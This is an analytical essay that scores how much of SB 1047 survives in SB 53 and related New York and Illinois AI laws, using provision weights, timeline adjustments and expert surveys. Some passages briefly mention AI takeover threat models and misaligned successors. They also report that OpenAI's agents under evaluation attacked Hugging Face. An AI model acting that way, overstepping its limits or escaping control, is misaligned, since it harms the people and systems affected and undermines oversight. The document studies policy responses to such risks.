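Suppose a draft law has two provisions. Incident reporting is already in force and has a weight of 60. Independent audits start in 2030 and have a weight of 40. Lawmakers then drop the audits and pass the rest. The short-timeline scorer expects 60% of the risk to fall before 2030, and the long-timeline scorer expects 12%. These numbers are illustrative.

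| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 60 × 1 = 60 | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| Audits from 2030 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 40 × 0.88 = 35.2 |
| Value of the draft | 76 | 95.2 |
| Value of the final law | 60 | 60 |
| Retention score | 60 / 76 = 79% | 60 / 95.2 = 63% |

The scorer who is more alarmed about the next few years reports a smaller loss without the audits, because they would have come too late for most of the danger that scorer expects. The long-timeline scorer reports a larger loss because they expect the audits to be running through nearly all the dangerous years.

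Both scorers give the final law 60 points, so the short-timeline scorer's 79% is higher only because that scorer gave the draft fewer points. Suppose both believe that the two provisions, applied from the first day, would have cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Both then credit the final law with a cut of 0.6 points, but the short-timeline scorer credits the draft with 0.76 and the long-timeline scorer with 0.95. Publishing "79% retained" on its own hides that, by the short-timeline scorer's estimate, the late start had removed nearly a quarter of the draft's potential value before anybody amended it. The draft's total should appear next to the percentage.

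Dropping the early provision reverses the order of the two scores. If lawmakers had kept the audits and removed the reporting, the short-timeline scorer would find 21% retained and the long-timeline scorer 37%. If every provision in a draft starts on the same day, *s* cancels out of the formula, so the timeline makes no difference.

### When the duties start

The three state laws start in stages:

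| Text | Duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, release reports, incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Incident reports, whistleblower protections | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety frameworks, independent audits | 1 January 2028 |
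| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Independent audits | 2030, but lawmakers dropped them |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that on 10 November New York opened the portal where large developers must register. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

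Scorers should take the start dates for Illinois from the statute itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, but its sections on frameworks and audits begin a year later. The sections on incident reports and whistleblowers give no later date, so they start with the Act. Another article in the National Law Review has a table that lists both under 2028. If the short-timeline scorer spreads the 60% evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029, each year holds 20% of the risk, so using the table's dates would reduce the value of both provisions by a fifth.

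The same arithmetic gives the value lost to delay. Rewind 93.5, a local news site, reports that Illinois lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was going through the legislature. In the enacted text, the later date applies to frameworks and audits. For the short-timeline scorer, audits that start in January 2028 keep 80% of the value they would have had in January 2027. For the long-timeline scorer, who expects 4% of the risk in each of those years, they keep 96%. A scorer can enter these figures as the retained share. A short timeline therefore makes removing a distant duty seem less serious and postponing an imminent one seem more serious.

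A duty may also start working later or earlier than its legal date. Illinois requires a large developer to hire an auditor once a year from 2028, and a company that hires one in December 2028 may not see the report until 2029. Whistleblowers in Illinois can report breaches of the state's Act during 2027, but its main duties begin later. However, a developer that expects its first audit in 2028 has a reason to put its records in order in 2027.

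The factor *s* also treats a provision as equally useful in every year after it starts, which is rarely true. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models above the 10^26 threshold will rise from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so duties tied to that threshold will apply to more models each year. The shutdown duty could lose value over the same period if models become harder to stop.

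### From a forecast to a share

Choosing *s* requires a forecast, and the prominent ones are more than twenty years apart, partly because they forecast different things.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if AI systems can do one day's work now, they will be able to do six to eight days' work a year later. To turn this rate into a date, the scorer still has to decide what length of task makes AI dangerous.

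The website Metaculus pools volunteers' predictions of when general AI will arrive. In late July 2026, its list of questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

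The wording of the question explains some of the gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance of happening by 2040, but the question defines it by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this definition so watered down that one can learn little about AI's effects from the forecast.

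None of these forecasts gives *s* directly, because a catastrophe may come some time after dangerous AI arrives. Two scorers who agree on the arrival date can therefore get very different values of *s*. Suppose AI capable of causing a catastrophe arrives in the middle of 2028. If the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, only 15% of it falls before 2030. If the risk lasts only two years, because by then either AI systems have taken over or people have learned to prevent a takeover, 75% falls before 2030.

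A threat model can change the timing adjustment by changing how the risk is spread over time. Forecasters usually express the risk of an engineered epidemic as a chance per year, and that risk continues for as long as capable attackers exist. A takeover, whether by misaligned AI or by a few people using AI, may be most likely in the first years after it becomes possible. Someone who fears a takeover can therefore expect more of the risk to come early than someone who fears misuse, even if both trust the same forecast. The illustrative 60% requires both an early arrival and a risk that peaks soon afterwards.

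### A weak law as a first step

A common defence of a weakened law is that legislators can strengthen it later. California's working group made a related argument when it called incident reporting a "critical first step" toward judging the costs and benefits of further regulation, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. A modest law that collects evidence seems to avoid both risks.

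SB 53 fits this version of the argument poorly because most of its reportable incidents require harm to have already happened. The most informative event of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, did not clearly trigger a report. The pressure to amend SB 53 came from publicity about the attack.

Events in Illinois support the first-step argument better. SB 53 served as a model for Illinois's SB 315, according to Mondaq. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the yearly audits that California dropped, starting two years earlier than the California draft proposed. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. Mondaq reads the three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. If that is right, California's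 large developers will face audits in 2028 anyway. Mondaq also notes that OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

Illinois will also test California's reason for waiting, because it gave the outside evaluation industry about eighteen months to prepare, while California gave it four years. People who commented on the working group's draft in March 2025 described outside evaluation as an immature field with no agreed standards and limited access to models. The California committee responded with the four-year period, although it also argued that government can help such a market grow and that accountability shouldn't have to wait for a disaster.

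New York's experience suggests the opposite. The RAISE Act, as the committee described it in July 2025, included independent audits, whistleblower protections, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect in January 2027 has no audits or whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. It now closely follows California's SB 53. That weak law may have limited how strong New York's could be, though Hochul might have insisted on the same cuts if SB 53 had never passed.

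How much credit a scorer should give for later amendments depends on the scorer's timeline. Suppose a draft applies both reporting (weight 60) and audits (weight 40) from the first day, and the final law again drops the audits. Without credit for amendments, both scorers give the law 60%. Now suppose both see a 50% chance that lawmakers will restore the audits from 2030. This adds 40 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8 points for the short-timeline scorer, for a total of 68%, and 17.6 points for the long-timeline scorer, for a total of about 78%. The first-step argument therefore adds more than twice as many points for the long-timeline scorer.

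The legislative calendar makes this worse for short timelines. California took sixteen months to go from passing SB 1047 to having SB 53 in force. In Illinois, the responsible state agency must publish its first yearly report, including any recommended changes to the Act, by 1 January 2029. If lawmakers waited for that report and then moved as quickly as they did with SB 315, new duties on the scale of the audits would start in January 2031. They could act sooner, perhaps after another public incident. But a scorer who expects most of the risk before 2030 should give very little value to a promise to fix the law later unless someone has already introduced the amendment.

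### The case for expecting slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is much more time than the short-timeline scorer assumes. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In their account, new AI methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products move at different speeds, and adoption depends on how fast organisations can change. Factories took almost forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to use it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

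They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly testing could expand.

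If change is this slow, institutions can adapt as problems appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The likely harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies.

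For a scorer who accepts this, the timing adjustment almost disappears, since nearly all the risk falls after any date in these laws. But incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protections would probably gain weight because they produce information. Mandatory shutdown capability and a ban on risky releases would lose weight, and their weights might even become negative. This would raise SB 53's score, because lawmakers kept the reporting and whistleblower protections and dropped the shutdown duty and the ban.

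The evidence about adoption is strongest for hospitals, factories and offices, which have good reasons to be careful. Hackers don't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators, and AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. At OpenAI in July 2026, however, the harm came from a model under evaluation that the company never planned to release. That single attack injured nobody and doesn't refute a prediction about decades, but it shows that harm can come before adoption.

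They also describe their view as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A scorer who agrees with them about the median still has to allow for being wrong. Suppose the scorer gives an 80% chance to slow change, in which 12% of the risk comes before 2030, and a 20% chance to fast change, in which 60% does. The simple average is about 22%. If the scorer also thinks the total risk is five times as high when change is fast, the average has to weight each case by its total risk, and the share before 2030 rises to about 39%. So a scorer who thinks slow change is four times as likely as fast change can still have good reason to care about a two-year delay.

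### Do timelines and threat models go together?

If the people who fear misalignment also tend to have short timelines, what looks like a disagreement about threats between two scorers could really be about dates. If audits start in 2030, a scorer who uses the misalignment list's weight of 20 for audits and expects 60% of the risk before 2030 would lower that weight to 8. A scorer who uses the misuse list's weight of 15 and expects 12% of the risk before 2030 would lower it only to 13.2, and so would now value audits more than the misalignment scorer does.

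There is reason to expect a link, because both views depend partly on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea and reject scenarios of sudden takeoff, so they expect a long timeline and doubt a takeover for the same reasons. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, rapid progress produces the misaligned successor. But misuse needs much less capable AI than a takeover does, so a scorer who fears a cyberattack next year and a misaligned superintelligence in 2050 needs a separate *s* for each threat.

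There is little survey evidence on whether the experts who fear misalignment are also the ones who expect trouble soonest. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates for general AI, which don't show what each expert fears most. Saeri and colleagues report panel averages, which can't show whether the same people hold both views. People who worry about misalignment are evidently not the only ones who expect trouble soon, though, since that panel saw a serious risk within five years from misuse and from power centralization. Measuring the link would take a survey that asks the same people when they expect a catastrophe and what they think will cause it, and reports the answers person by person. Until somebody publishes one, a scorer who compares two verdicts should ask each author when they expect the danger as well as which threat they have in mind.

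## Checking the weights against expert surveys and forecasts

The weights for misuse, misalignment and power concentration come from arguments about how each provision would work, which can be coherent but wrong. Expert surveys offer a partial check. If the threat model matters as much as the three lists imply, experts should rate the same safety measure very differently depending on the danger they have in mind.

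### What 76 experts thought of 27 measures

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came close to testing this. In August 2024, the month California's legislature passed SB 1047, they invited 303 specialists to rate 27 measures that AI companies could take, and 76 finished the survey. Respondents used a five-point scale to say whether they agreed that each measure would reduce each of four risks:

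- disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack
- harm to democratic processes, such as elections and civil debate
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and other serious threats to public health
- harmful bias and discrimination

Five of the six provisions have a fairly close match among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend most strongly. The table compares the survey's results with the weights from the three lists. Each percentage range runs from the risk area with the least agreement to the one with the most.

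| Provision | Nearest measure in the survey | Agreement that it would work | Weight for misuse / misalignment / power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protections | Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 5 / 15 / 45 |
| Pre-deployment testing | Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | 40 / 20 / 5 |
| Incident reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses, plus sharing of security information | 70–91% | 15 / 15 / 20 |
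| Independent audit | Outside audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% | 15 / 20 / 20 |
| Shutdown capability | Red lines that an outside body sets, with preparations to halt at once if a model crosses one | 51–78% | 5 / 25 / 0 |

The measure closest to compute reporting, registering large training runs with a state authority before they start, did not make the top eight.

Experts' ratings vary with the risk, but much less than the lists suggest. Whistleblower protections and testing have the weights that differ most between the lists, but their ratings differ least across the survey's risk areas. In every area, at least two-thirds of respondents agreed that whistleblower protections would help. This includes the area covering biological weapons, although the misuse list gives these protections only 5 points out of 100.

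If a scorer converted the survey's percentages directly into weights for these five provisions, each provision would get between 13 and 27 points out of 100, even with the combination of figures that most raised or lowered its weight. The weights in the three lists range from 0 to 45.

Among the top eight measures, agreement varied most for filtering user inputs and model outputs, from 51% to 84%. None of the six provisions requires this filtering. A filter can probably spot a virus's genetic sequence more easily than a slightly slanted answer, so its value depends on the threat. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower rules can help uncover any kind of problem. If this difference explains the pattern, the threat model should matter most for narrow technical rules, and frontier AI laws contain few of those.

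Experts also disagree when they are all considering the same risk. In the area where outside audits did worst, 38% of respondents did not agree that they would help, compared with 13% in the area where they did best. For most of these measures, the share who did not agree in the weakest area is larger than the difference in agreement between the weakest and strongest areas. Some of the disagreement attributed to threat models may therefore come from other sources, such as different opinions of auditors.

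### Why agreement is a poor guide to weights

A weight measures how much a provision reduces risk, while the survey measures how many experts think it reduces risk at all. Suppose 90% of experts think incident reporting would cut a risk by 1%, half think a shutdown duty would cut the same risk by 30%, and the rest in each case think the measure would do nothing. More experts agree that incident reporting helps, but the average expected reduction is 0.9% for reporting and 15% for the shutdown duty. Uuk and colleagues caution that a high percentage doesn't mean the experts want lawmakers to adopt the measure, since the survey didn't cover costs.

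The survey's instructions probably removed much of the variation too. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that each measure was legally required, carried out well by companies and supervised by a capable regulator. Whistleblower protections got 45 points against power concentration because executives might falsify the tests and the regulator might be part of the plot. Anyone who assumes honest tests and a competent regulator has set that threat model aside. Several respondents complained that the measures' value depended on significant "ifs" of this kind.

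The survey also did not cover two of the three threat models, loss of control of AI and power concentration. One of its four risk areas, harm to democratic processes, overlaps with power concentration, but AI can damage elections and public debate without anybody seizing power. An expert who is thinking about fake campaign videos has little reason to rate whistleblowers above filters. Two other areas, critical sectors and biological or similar weapons, belong mostly to misuse, and the fourth, discrimination, belongs to none of the three threat models. The lists would therefore predict small differences between most of the risks the survey compares.

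Some respondents asked for more specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop new pathogens, or a group outside government modifying a model for malicious purposes. The misuse weight for compute reporting also changed between 20 and 5 depending on whether the threat was a state or a non-state actor. Without a scenario, one expert may have rated a measure against a hostile state and another against a lone attacker, and the average would hide the difference.

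The sample has weaknesses as well. Only a quarter of the invited experts finished the survey, and another 29 started but didn't finish. About 40% worked in universities, 40% in nonprofits and 8% in industry, so few respondents would have to carry out the measures themselves. Three of the six researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. With 76 answers, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about ten points. The comparison between the four areas is more reliable because the same people rated all of them, but a nine-point range could still contain a lot of noise.

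The experts' written comments may be more useful to a scorer than the percentages. Several experts stressed that incident reports should be prompt and include near misses. SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's near-miss reporting, so the high agreement on incident reporting applies better to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Several also said that the value of pre-deployment assessments depends heavily on who does them, because a company has an interest in releasing its model. If these experts are right, the retained shares of 0.7 for incident reporting and 0.5 for testing look generous.

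Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the ten measures that would work best together. Outside audits before deployment were the most common choice, included by almost two-thirds of experts, although incident reporting had the highest agreement when measures were rated individually. Some measures, including wider access for outside researchers, did better individually than in combination. Experts may have seen them as overlapping with audits, which would support the earlier point that adding up provisions one by one can mislead. But Uuk and colleagues warn that the differences might only reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

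Critics of SB 1047 had called its shutdown duty technically infeasible, but only 3% of respondents said that about the survey's shutdown measure, red lines with an immediate halt. The two measures are only loosely comparable, since the survey's version has an outside body choose the red lines, while SB 1047 let each developer decide when to shut down.

The survey is a mild reason to narrow the spread between the lists. The 5 points for whistleblower protections on the misuse list are the easiest to question. A scorer who trusts the survey could raise them to 10 and take the extra 5 points from compute reporting, whose weight was already the least certain on that list.

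### How likely experts think each danger is

Weights within one threat model don't depend on how probable it is, but a scorer who worries about several dangers must decide how much each one counts. One source of numbers for this is the Delphi study of 272 experts, in which Saeri and colleagues asked for the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights or democracy on a global scale.

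| Risk in the study | Threat model | Chance with no extra safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21% | 12% | 84 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Power centralization | Power concentration | 18% | 11% | 80 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse and misalignment | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |

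The 17% for AI pursuing its own goals is the sum of the 9% that remains with safeguards and the eight-point reduction that Saeri and colleagues report. On these numbers, the three threat models are about equally likely, and the uncertainty is larger than the differences between them. The 95% interval is 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for power centralization.

But the categories don't line up neatly with the threat models. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, weapons design and hacking, whether a malicious person exploits them, a misaligned system uses them or something fails by accident. Splitting its 21.5% between misuse and misalignment would require asking further questions. Adding it to either row would also double-count, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both this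 category and "weapons and cyberattacks".

The study also defines power centralization broadly, as a concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. That includes a handful of companies becoming enormously rich without breaking any law, so the 18% figure probably overestimates the chance that a few people gain power nobody can check.

Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so each row comes from a partly different group. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The averages are therefore weak evidence that experts in general consider the three dangers equally likely, and may mainly reflect each group's concern about its own subject.

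One question avoids this problem, because all the experts saw the whole list of 24 risks and picked their three biggest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). The only figure for misaligned AI, 18%, comes from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The article also lists fraud and scams as the top concern, which contradicts the study, so the 18% figure needs checking.

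The experts' choices were widely spread. If they had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, and the most popular one got only about twice that. At most about 68% of the panel chose weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization or misaligned AI, and that assumes no expert chose more than one of the three. At least three in ten experts therefore chose none of them, if the 18% is right. Some of these experts may have chosen dangerous capabilities to express the same fears. But at least one in ten chose none of the four, and a law aimed at mass casualties and billion-dollar accidents offers little to someone whose main worry is disinformation or job losses.

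### What the safeguards scenario leaves out

The experts estimated that pragmatic safeguards would reduce every chance in the table by between two-fifths and a half. These estimates don't show how much a law like SB 1047 was worth against each threat, because Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. They kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that different experts imagined different policies. They also note that a risk with a higher starting point has more room to fall.

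The same study gives a reason to think that some of a law's value belongs to no single provision. Competitive dynamics, meaning companies or countries rushing out unsafe systems to get ahead, fell furthest in relative terms among the most severe risks, from 16.6% to 7%. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A company that slows down to be careful falls behind its competitors, while everybody shares the benefit. Any duty that binds all the large developers removes part of that disadvantage. None of the three lists counts this effect toward a provision's value. A scorer who thinks this effect important should look at how many developers the final law covers, and how serious the consequences of ignoring it are, before comparing individual duties.

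The panel was clearer about who ought to act. For most of the 24 risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively little to companies that supply computing power or data. That fits the low weights for compute reporting against misaligned AI, though Saeri and colleagues concede that their category combined data and computing suppliers, which have different responsibilities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes from these answers that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers never asked the panel which rules would work.

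The researchers also did not separate the risk that AI adds from the risk that would exist without it. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may just be getting associated with risks that already existed. Cyberattacks are an obvious example. Saeri and colleagues raised their threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because existing estimates already put current damage above $10 billion.

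The scores should reflect only the risk that AI models add, because a law on the models can remove only that part. The biological forecasts used for the misuse weights gave separate figures for the risk with and without AI, so the added risk can be calculated from them, but it can't be calculated from the Delphi figures. The Delphi experts also answered between September and November 2025, before SB 53 took effect and at least eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of them might now give misaligned AI a higher figure.

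### How far debate narrows the gap

People with a record of accurate forecasting usually give lower chances of extreme outcomes than specialists do. Saeri and colleagues raise this point about their own panel, which they chose for its knowledge of AI risks and not for its forecasting record. They cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournaments' threshold for a catastrophe was hundreds of millions of deaths, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with the panel's.

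The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which 22 participants worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried group consisted of specialists, and the sceptical group was mostly superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved substantially toward the other. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

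The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement may therefore remain after the next few years of evidence.

The two groups agreed far more about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong, and less about whether AI is dangerous at all.

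Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points to a different cause of disagreement, unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument behind the fear of an AI takeover, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Still, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

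The two views resemble a division between threat models. People who see AI as a controllable tool have reason to worry about who holds it, and so about misuse or power concentration, while people who see it as an uncontrollable agent worry about misalignment. Field's result suggests that explaining the arguments might shift some people from one set of weights to the other. The adversarial collaboration is a reason to expect less from explanation, since its participants still disagreed after weeks of explaining their views to each other. The two findings are compatible if explanation mainly helps people who have never met the arguments, and legislators and voters may be more likely than the participants to be new to them.

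The gap between 20% and 0.12% need not affect how a law scores against misalignment alone, because the weights are shares of the law's risk reduction, whatever its size. The two groups' scores will differ when they combine several threat models, because the sceptics will give the misalignment list very little influence on the result.

### A survey that would test the weights

Saeri and colleagues recommend a Delphi study of how effective and practical particular safeguards are. To test the three lists, such a study would have to ask about legal duties as a bill words them, because the survey by Uuk and colleagues shows how much detail is lost when a question covers "audits" in general. Each expert would divide 100 points among the six provisions three times, once for each threat model, given a concrete scenario and a realistic regulator. The experts would also say which danger worries them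 most and when they expect it.

The answers would show how much each expert's weights change between scenarios and how much experts differ on the same scenario. Testing, for example, has a weight of 40 against misuse and 5 against power concentration. If a typical expert also moved it by about 35 points between those two scenarios, while experts stayed within ten points of each other on the same scenario, the threat model would explain most of the disagreement. If a typical expert moved it by ten points and experts were 35 points apart on the same scenario, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps how much each expert trusts companies, auditors or the state. The 2024 survey's results are closer to the second pattern, but its questions were milder than the ones that divide scorers.

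## Calculating and combining the retention scores

A retention score is the sum of six products, each a provision's weight in SB 1047 times the share retained in SB 53. Each cell under a threat model gives the weight, followed by the product, which is the points left in SB 53.

| Provision | Retained share | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 0.5 | 40 → 20 | 20 → 10 | 5 → 2.5 |
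| Independent audit | 0 | 15 → 0 | 20 → 0 | 20 → 0 |
| Shutdown capability | 0 | 5 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Incident reporting | 0.7 | 15 → 10.5 | 15 → 10.5 | 20 → 14 |
| Whistleblower protections | 0.8 | 5 → 4 | 15 → 12 | 45 → 36 |
| Compute reporting | 0 | 20 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Total | | 100 → 34.5 | 100 → 32.5 | 100 → 52.5 |

Each set of weights adds up to 100, so the totals are also the retention scores: 34.5% for misuse, 32.5% for misalignment and 52.5% for power concentration. The timing factor *s* makes almost no difference here, because all of SB 1047's duties would have applied by 2026.

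The misuse and misalignment scorers disagree about five of the six weights, but their final scores differ by only two points. The misuse scorer gives testing 20 more points, which adds 10 points to the misuse score because SB 53 kept half of testing. The misalignment scorer gives whistleblower protections 10 more points, which adds 8 points to the misalignment score because SB 53 kept four-fifths of those protections. The scorers also differ by 5 points on audits, 20 on shutdown capability and 15 on compute reporting, but these weights add nothing to either score because lawmakers deleted all three provisions.

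So two scorers can report nearly the same number while disagreeing about what the law lost. Of the deleted duties, the misuse scorer would restore compute reporting first, while the misalignment scorer would restore shutdown capability first. Their near-agreement also depends on testing's retained share. If that share were below 0.4, the misalignment scorer would report the higher score.

The power concentration score is higher almost entirely because of whistleblower protections, which contribute 36 points. That is more than either of the other scorers gives all of SB 53.

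### Checking the weights before using them

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for combining several measures into one number, points out that weights in a formula like this one are trade-offs, because a gain on one item can make up for a loss on another. People often assign them by asking how important a topic is instead. The misuse scorer gives testing 40 points and whistleblower protections 5, which implies that losing a tenth of the testing duty is as bad as losing four-fifths of the whistleblower rules, since either loss lowers the score by 4 points. Anyone who finds this absurd should change the weights before reporting a score.

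*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide to comparing policy options, recommends a related check called swing weighting, which considers both how much each criterion matters and how far apart the best and worst options are on it. For an AI law, the swing is the difference between having no duty and having the duty as the earlier text worded it. SB 1047's shutdown duty didn't cover escaped copies, so its swing is smaller than the topic suggests, and 50 points may be too many even for someone who thinks it vital to be able to stop a runaway model.

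The formula also treats provisions as substitutes for each other, which is sometimes wrong. Strong whistleblower rules may partly replace audits, but they can't halt a model. The OECD handbook suggests multiplying instead of adding when one item should not fully make up for another. The scorer raises each retained share to the power of its weight (as a fraction of 1) and multiplies the results. If any provision with a positive weight has a retained share of 0, the product is 0. SB 53 would then score 0% on all three lists, since each gives some weight to audits. That is too harsh, because an incident report is still useful in a state without audits. Still, a scorer who finds the product more accurate should say so and not publish the sum alone.

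### How far apart two scorers can be

For any two scorers who use the same retained shares, there is a limit on the gap between their scores:

gap ≤ ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between their weights, as fractions) × (highest retained share − lowest retained share)

This is because one scorer's list can be turned into the other's by moving points between provisions. Every point that leaves one provision arrives at another, so adding up the differences counts each moved point twice, and halving the sum gives the number of points moved. A moved point changes the score most when it moves between the provisions with the lowest and highest retained shares, which are 0 and 0.8 for SB 53. *Partially ordered models* (2010), a mathematics paper, proves the general result for any two weighted averages of the same numbers.

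| Pair | Sum of differences in weight | Points moved | Limit on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and misalignment | 70 | 35 | 28 | 2 |
| Misuse and power concentration | 100 | 50 | 40 | 18 |
| Misalignment and power concentration | 80 | 40 | 32 | 20 |

With only two provisions, the gap always equals the limit. In the earlier example with testing and whistleblower protections, turning one list into the other meant moving 60 points across a spread of 1, and the scores were 60 points apart. With six provisions, some moves cancel out or shift points between two deleted duties, so the gap is usually smaller than the limit.

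The threat model can therefore make a large difference only if lawmakers cut some provisions much more than others and the scorers disagree about the value of those provisions. If every provision loses the same share, the spread is zero and the threat model makes no difference.

The limit also helps diagnose disagreements. Suppose the misuse and misalignment scorers published scores 45 points apart. Their weights can explain at most 28 of those points, so they must also have used different baselines, lists of provisions or retained shares, and arguing about threat models wouldn't settle the disagreement.

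Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions, equal weights can replace the fitted ones in a regression with almost no loss of accuracy. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that equal weights are quite robust for predicting a numerical outcome. Both results are about predictions that researchers can check against data from many cases. A retention score describes a single law and has no measured outcome to check it against, so these results are not a reason to skip the weights. Equal weights give SB 53 a score of 33%, close to the misuse and misalignment scores but about 19 points below the one for power concentration.

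Equal weights aren't neutral either, as the OECD handbook warns, because the result depends on how the scorer divides the list into entries. Suppose a scorer splits whistleblower protections into two entries, one for what staff may report and one for their remedies, each with a retained share of 0.8. The equal-weight score rises from 33% to 40%, although the law is the same. The three lists of weights avoid this problem if the scorer divides the original points between the two new entries.

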